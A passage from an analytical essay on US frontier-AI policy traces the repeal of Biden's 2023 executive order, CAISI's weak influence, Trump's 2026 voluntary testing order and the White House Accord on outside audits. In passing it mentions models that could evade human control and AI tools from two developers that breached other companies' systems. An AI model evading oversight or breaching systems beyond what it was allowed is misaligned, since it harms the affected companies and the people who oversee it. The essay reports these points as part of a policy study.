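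CAISI had little say when the government finally restricted frontier models in 2026, through Commerce Department export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and that the test results made little difference. Commerce had both legal power and technical experts, but nothing required its officials to listen to those experts. There was a milder split between authority and expertise under Biden. Allen told Kelly that he would naturally have expected her institute to run the reporting scheme for large models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security held the legal authority.

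The testing that the White House now prefers is also voluntary, but much of it is secret. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order has national security agencies set a classified threshold for a model's hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to let the government examine any model above that threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the federation objects that no outsider can catch errors.

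The administration settled the details of its cybersecurity tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the framework. This secrecy defeats the mechanism Allen described, since a bank cannot hold its supplier to a standard it has never seen, though there may be good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test from hackers.

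Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence or suppress the center's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center the attention and money it lacked at NIST.

The British institute has no direct regulatory power either, but Transformer judged it more influential within its government. It contributes to regulation and works with the national cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This evidence is imperfect, since a company's report need not include everything the government told it, but it suggests that Allen was right to think a safety body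 could matter without being a regulator. For CAISI, though, good researchers and NIST's reputation were not enough without money and political support.

Some members of Congress doubt that CAISI belongs in NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law, allow it $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. In committee, some lawmakers considered moving it to another department because Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license the organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

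## Whether an executive order was enough

Allen and Adamson wrote in the Forecast that the order depended on Congress. They wondered whether AI would remain "a largely bipartisan issue" and how quickly a bill could pass with an election coming, but they did not explain which parts of the order would fail without Congress. A CSIS commentary by Lewis, Benson and Frank had been more specific three months earlier.

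### Where the president's powers ran out

Lewis, Benson and Frank called Congress "the biggest obstacle to progress in making AI safer", and privacy was their clearest example. Some agencies were confident that they could already regulate AI, but an executive order could protect personal data only to a limited extent without a new law, which the three thought unlikely. On immigration, Biden could speed up visas for foreign researchers but could not raise the cap on skilled-worker visas, which Congress sets. His new standards for biological synthesis (making genetic material to order) covered only federally funded projects, though the three noted that many experts saw this field as AI's most likely near-term danger.

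Lewis, Benson and Frank also found the order thin for other reasons. On discrimination and workers, Biden mostly asked for studies and best practices, which they thought raised the problems without really addressing them. Watermarks and tools for detecting fakes were not new, and few people had adopted them. They called the order a kind of work plan because agencies still had to turn most of it into action, and they considered those agencies understaffed.

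They praised the order as "levelheaded" because it avoided phrases like "existential risk" and dealt with concrete problems such as security, privacy and discrimination. The order does avoid such phrases, but its legal definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could evade human control, which is one of the fears behind the term "existential risk". They also expected the reporting requirement to make developers think harder about the effects of their products.

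The agencies coped better than this commentary might suggest. In December 2024 Buchanan told Allen, according to the CSIS transcript, that the administration had finished "100 percent of those deliverables on time". Like Kelly's similar claim, this is true only if drafts count. Even so, officials wrote most of what Biden had asked for without a new law. They needed Congress more afterward, to make companies follow the guidance and to keep the program going under a president who disliked it.

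### The case that Biden had gone too far

Many critics thought instead that the order went too far. NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, called it a "red tape wishlist" that would discourage investment and damage America's technological lead. In a March 2024 op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash", Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm warned that "aggressive regulation" could deprive the country of global leadership in AI and the prosperity that would come with it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In its platform that year, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order.

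A 2025 post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, called the order a "top-down, one-size-fits-all measure" that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. "One-size-fits-all" poorly describes an order that gave work to more than 50 federal bodies, by the count of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The warning about capture is more serious. Allen and Adamson had raised the same danger, citing the worry that AI executives would use technical complexity to get the rules they wanted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had welcomed the order as "another critical step forward", but his support doesn't settle whether it invited capture, because a giant company may be happy with rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

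The reporting duty was unlikely to have that effect, since it would have applied to only a few large companies. Training runs also kept growing while the order was in force, although this is weak evidence about the rule's effect, since the government never finished it.

Much of the disagreement was about what the order would lead to. Cruz wanted a "very light touch" in regulation, and Buchanan used nearly the same words to describe what the administration had done. In early 2024, the order's binding requirements for developers amounted to a confidential survey. But critics who expected voluntary standards to become mandatory could point to the order's plans for critical infrastructure.

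### Allen's statements before and after the election

Allen's later remarks are more about whether the order would last than whether it was strict enough. In October 2024, he returned to the limits of presidential power in his guide to the national security memorandum that the order had required.

In their analysis of the memorandum, Allen and Goldston credited the White House with identifying the right problems in hiring, purchasing and cybersecurity, but noted that agencies had struggled with them for years. Energy was the clearest example of the limits on executive action that the Forecast had raised earlier. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, wanted to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts to a national grid of about 1,250 gigawatts to power AI data centers. Allen and Goldston wrote that the executive branch could do little to increase funding for this without new budget legislation.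 The memorandum told agencies to "coordinate" on permits, and the two read this as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the real authority.

The memorandum's timing was also a problem. Allen and Goldston noted that a new president would be in office for many of its deadlines, whoever won the election. The AI Safety Institute, for example, had 180 days from 24 October 2024 to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. That deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months into the next presidency. Allen and Goldston expected Kamala Harris to continue most of Biden's AI policy. They thought Donald Trump might depart from it dramatically, but might also cancel only parts of the memorandum, since he too wanted more electricity for AI.

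After Trump won, Allen asked Buchanan which parts of the order were so important that dropping them would break something. Buchanan wouldn't choose, but he predicted "far more continuity than not continuity", with disagreements mainly over how domestic agencies dealt with AI. He was confident that the new team would want common technical standards, because companies did not want 50 sets of them in the United States and 193 around the world. Allen was most confident about the work on energy. Buchanan also conceded that the government had "very little control over what companies put out", which is close to what the order's doubters had been arguing.

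In a CSIS podcast on 14 January 2025 about a later Biden order, on AI infrastructure, Allen distinguished between having an order on the books and having a White House that is "cracking the whip" on agencies to carry it out. Biden officials had told CSIS that the infrastructure order was about the most they could do without Congress. Allen expected the order to survive in altered form because Trump cared about energy.

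His distinction also applies to the 2023 order, and it complicates the reservation he and Adamson had published a year earlier. A law is harder to cancel than an order, but agencies can still neglect it if the president takes no interest in it. Congress could have made the reporting requirement last longer without ensuring that anyone would read the reports.

CSIS's summary of Allen's podcast episode on the repeal gives no verdict on it.

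### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked the order through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which canceled many of Biden's measures at once. The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), called the AI order the centerpiece of Biden's approach and noted that Trump had signaled the move for months. According to ARI, the immediate legal effect was to end the requirement that frontier developers share safety test results with the government.

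Unfinished rules also faced a regulatory freeze that Trump imposed the same day, which Robusto described in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an ARI explainer. The freeze stopped agencies from proposing new rules, or putting recently published ones into effect, until the new administration had reviewed them. It therefore held up Commerce's proposed reporting rule, regardless of whether the rule still had a purpose. Robusto thought the finished products of Biden's order would probably survive unless the administration objected to a particular one.

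Trump signed his own AI order that Thursday, 23 January. According to Mintz (2025), another law firm, the order made it national policy to "enhance America's global AI dominance", asked Trump's advisers for an action plan, and required a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. When the plan came out in July 2025, Katherine Forrest called it "at least a framework for a replacement" on a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

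The Action Plan kept some of what NIST had built. It recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and it gave the renamed AI Safety Institute, CAISI, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Buchanan's forecast of continuity was partly right about national security and standards, but wrong about the one legal duty Biden had placed on developers.

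The number of developers with voluntary testing agreements, on the other hand, grew from two in 2024 to five by June 2026. Lewis, Benson and Frank had said in 2023 that American regulation would need "durable buy-in" from industry, and the agreements had enough of it to outlast the order. Their obvious weakness is that a company can stop taking part.

Presidents also did not always need a new law to bind AI companies. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models relied on powers Congress had granted long before. Allen and Adamson's reservation is strongest where no existing statute fits, as with privacy, or where a program needs money.

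### The orders and promises of 2026

The White House returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and others in the White House objected, and the idea was dropped.

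Trump instead signed his voluntary testing order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June. He had planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the signing at the last minute. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the final text nearly identical to a draft Politico had published in May. The one notable change cut the government's early access to powerful new models from up to 90 days to 30.

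In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta, Allen's successor at the AI center, and Lauryn Williams, deputy director of the Strategic Technologies Program that Lewis had once led, called Trump's order "a tentative step in the right direction". They doubted that it would change much, because most leading developers already let CAISI test their models. They also questioned the choice of the Treasury to lead a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, since Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the National Cyber Director had more of the expertise but were only to be consulted. They saw the White House chief of staff's role in deciding which models the scheme covered as a sign that politics might outrank technical judgment.

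Lewis, Benson and Frank had worried that agencies had too few people, and Mehta and Williams now worried that the experts would be in the wrong positions. Allen had left CSIS by then and seems not to have commented publicly on the June order. Mehta hosted a discussion of it on the center's podcast on 11 June.

Trump's June order went further than Biden's in one respect, because it invites officials to examine a model itself instead of requiring reports about it. It also selects models by their hacking ability, which avoids using computing power as a rough substitute for danger. But it covers a much narrower set of risks, and developers can decline the examination. Republican politicians, at least, no longer treated evaluation as an obstacle to innovation. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed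 "evaluation frameworks for advanced AI systems" among the order's aims.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a wider set of promises, the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed in later reports under SpaceX) committed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

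The accord gained a timetable in December, after officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews have dates in January.

| Part of the 2023 order | Form in which it returned in 2026 | Force |
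|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and safety tests | Government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners | Voluntary |
| Red-teaming based on NIST guidance | Testing agreements with CAISI; outside auditors under the accord | Voluntary |
| Use of AI to find and fix software flaws | Treasury clearinghouse and new cybersecurity policies | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies |
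| Reports on large computing clusters | No counterpart in the June order or the accord | None |
| Measures on discrimination and workers | No counterpart in the June order or the accord | None |

The accord resembles the promises that companies made to Biden before he signed his order. Those promises included testing by outsiders. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. No such federal regulations followed, so by that wording the old promises had not expired when companies made new ones to Trump.

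The new promises are firmer on outside checks, which Biden's order never required. The accord addresses Allen and Adamson's question about how third-party testing would work by providing for auditors and setting a date. But an audit of a company's controls may involve little or no testing of its models. Each company will also hire its own auditor, so a milder form of the conflict of interest that troubled Allen and Adamson could return.

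Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. To do that, the administration would have to find an existing statute that fits, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for a new one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal framework for AI in June 2026, but Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law.
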